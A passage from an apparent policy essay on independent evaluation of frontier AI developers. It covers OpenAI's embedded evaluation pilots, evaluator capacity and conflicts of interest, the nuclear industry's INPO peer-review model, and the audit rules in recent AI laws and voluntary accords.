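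These answers justify the programme as a pilot, but they don't show that it meets Altman's promise. A narrow pilot is still worth having, since six weeks may be enough for Transluce to find a bad test. Most of OpenAI's employees presumably can't see everything in the company either, but they normally have colleagues who can mention a problem nobody thought to put in the scope. As thezvi points out, none of the four organisations is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That would require broad access to messages and decisions more than access to a model.

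OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It should include more models and information about how test results affect releases. If OpenAI provides that, the November terms will look more like a first step than a retreat. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreements, warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or their findings had little influence on decisions.

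### Outside evaluators have trouble growing too

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, the equivalent of one person working full-time for two years. Keeping six people at each of four developers all year would take 24 people, plus others to test new releases and investigate accidents. In earlier years, METR staff said they couldn't promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice, but they considered developers' reluctance to share information and access a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity.

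Funding has become less scarce. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If each additional person cost $600,000 a year, including computing power and support, that would pay for about 39 people for three years. METR has to divide its staff among testing models, judging risks, studying monitoring systems and investigating incidents.

Developers can hire away the people evaluators train. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes two such moves. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI. These moves bring experience into internal safety units, but they also mean that an outside evaluator may be judging a future employer, which offers shares that a nonprofit can't match.

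OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A long ban on evaluation staff joining the developer would reduce their temptation to please it, but would also make evaluation jobs less attractive to talented people. Evaluation organizations could compensate by paying more, if their donors agreed.

Better pay wouldn't make evaluators less dependent on developers for access. An evaluator that loses OpenAI as a client can't easily replace it, because only a few companies build the most capable models. If a developer drops its strictest evaluator, other evaluators will notice. Growth can increase this pressure, since an evaluator with 100 salaries to pay may be more afraid of losing access than one with ten. Guaranteed funding would help, as would a fixed period of access that the developer couldn't end because it disliked a finding.

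### How nuclear operators inspected one another

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other power companies, visit a plant roughly every two years, watch its staff at work, and compare what they see with best practice elsewhere. Each visit ends in a grade. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest.

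In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains why nuclear plant operators accepted evaluations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each company had a stake in the others' competence. The operators' shared insurer also took INPO's grades into account, which gave them a financial reason to listen. INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that could close a plant.

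Peer pressure sometimes took years to work and needed a regulator's help. INPO's inspectors saw much of the problem at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and criticised it repeatedly, but the plant didn't change enough. In March 1987 the commission shut it down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism directly to the power company's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

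American reactors became more reliable, with far fewer emergency shutdowns by the late 1990s than in 1980. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because government regulation also became stricter and operators gained experience.

AI developers would find peer review harder than nuclear power companies did. Most power companies had local monopolies when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so they could teach a neighbour to run a reactor well without losing customers to it. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, and an engineer visiting a rival might learn how to copy its best model. The two companies did test each other's publicly available models in 2025, which shows that some peer review is possible, but they didn't inspect each other's monitoring or watch each other's staff at work.

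Developers share some of the nuclear companies' fear that one company's accident will hurt them all. The Hugging Face attack brought calls to regulate the whole industry, including companies that had no part in it. Rivals inspecting each other could limit the commercial risk by checking security, alert handling and release procedures and leaving training methods to independent evaluators. They would still need an agency able to punish a developer that kept getting poor grades.

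### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how much outside evaluators were involved with each new frontier model. The act does not require an audit, so a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign it agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose the most serious risks. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator.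 The shortage of evaluators can therefore excuse developers from outside evaluation.

In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring outside audits of large AI developers. The law is too new to have produced evidence about how well such audits work, but Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits suggest looking at who chooses and pays the auditors. Most factories there that broke the pollution limit still got a clean report because they hired the auditors themselves.

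Europe's Digital Services Act has a similar weakness. Since 2023 it has required the largest social media platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The Act bans fees that depend on the result, but each company still chooses its auditor. American law on company accounts is modestly better. Since 2002 it has required a committee of independent directors, rather than management, to appoint a listed company's auditor and set the auditor's fee. AI laws could copy that rule even before anyone sets up a central fund.

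Six companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. In a post quoted by ITPro, OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for these commitments. The accord helps mainly because rivals have made the same promise, so a developer that pays for an audit has less reason to fear bearing the cost alone. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A signatory could replace an auditor whose findings it disliked, and the others would have no legal way to object.
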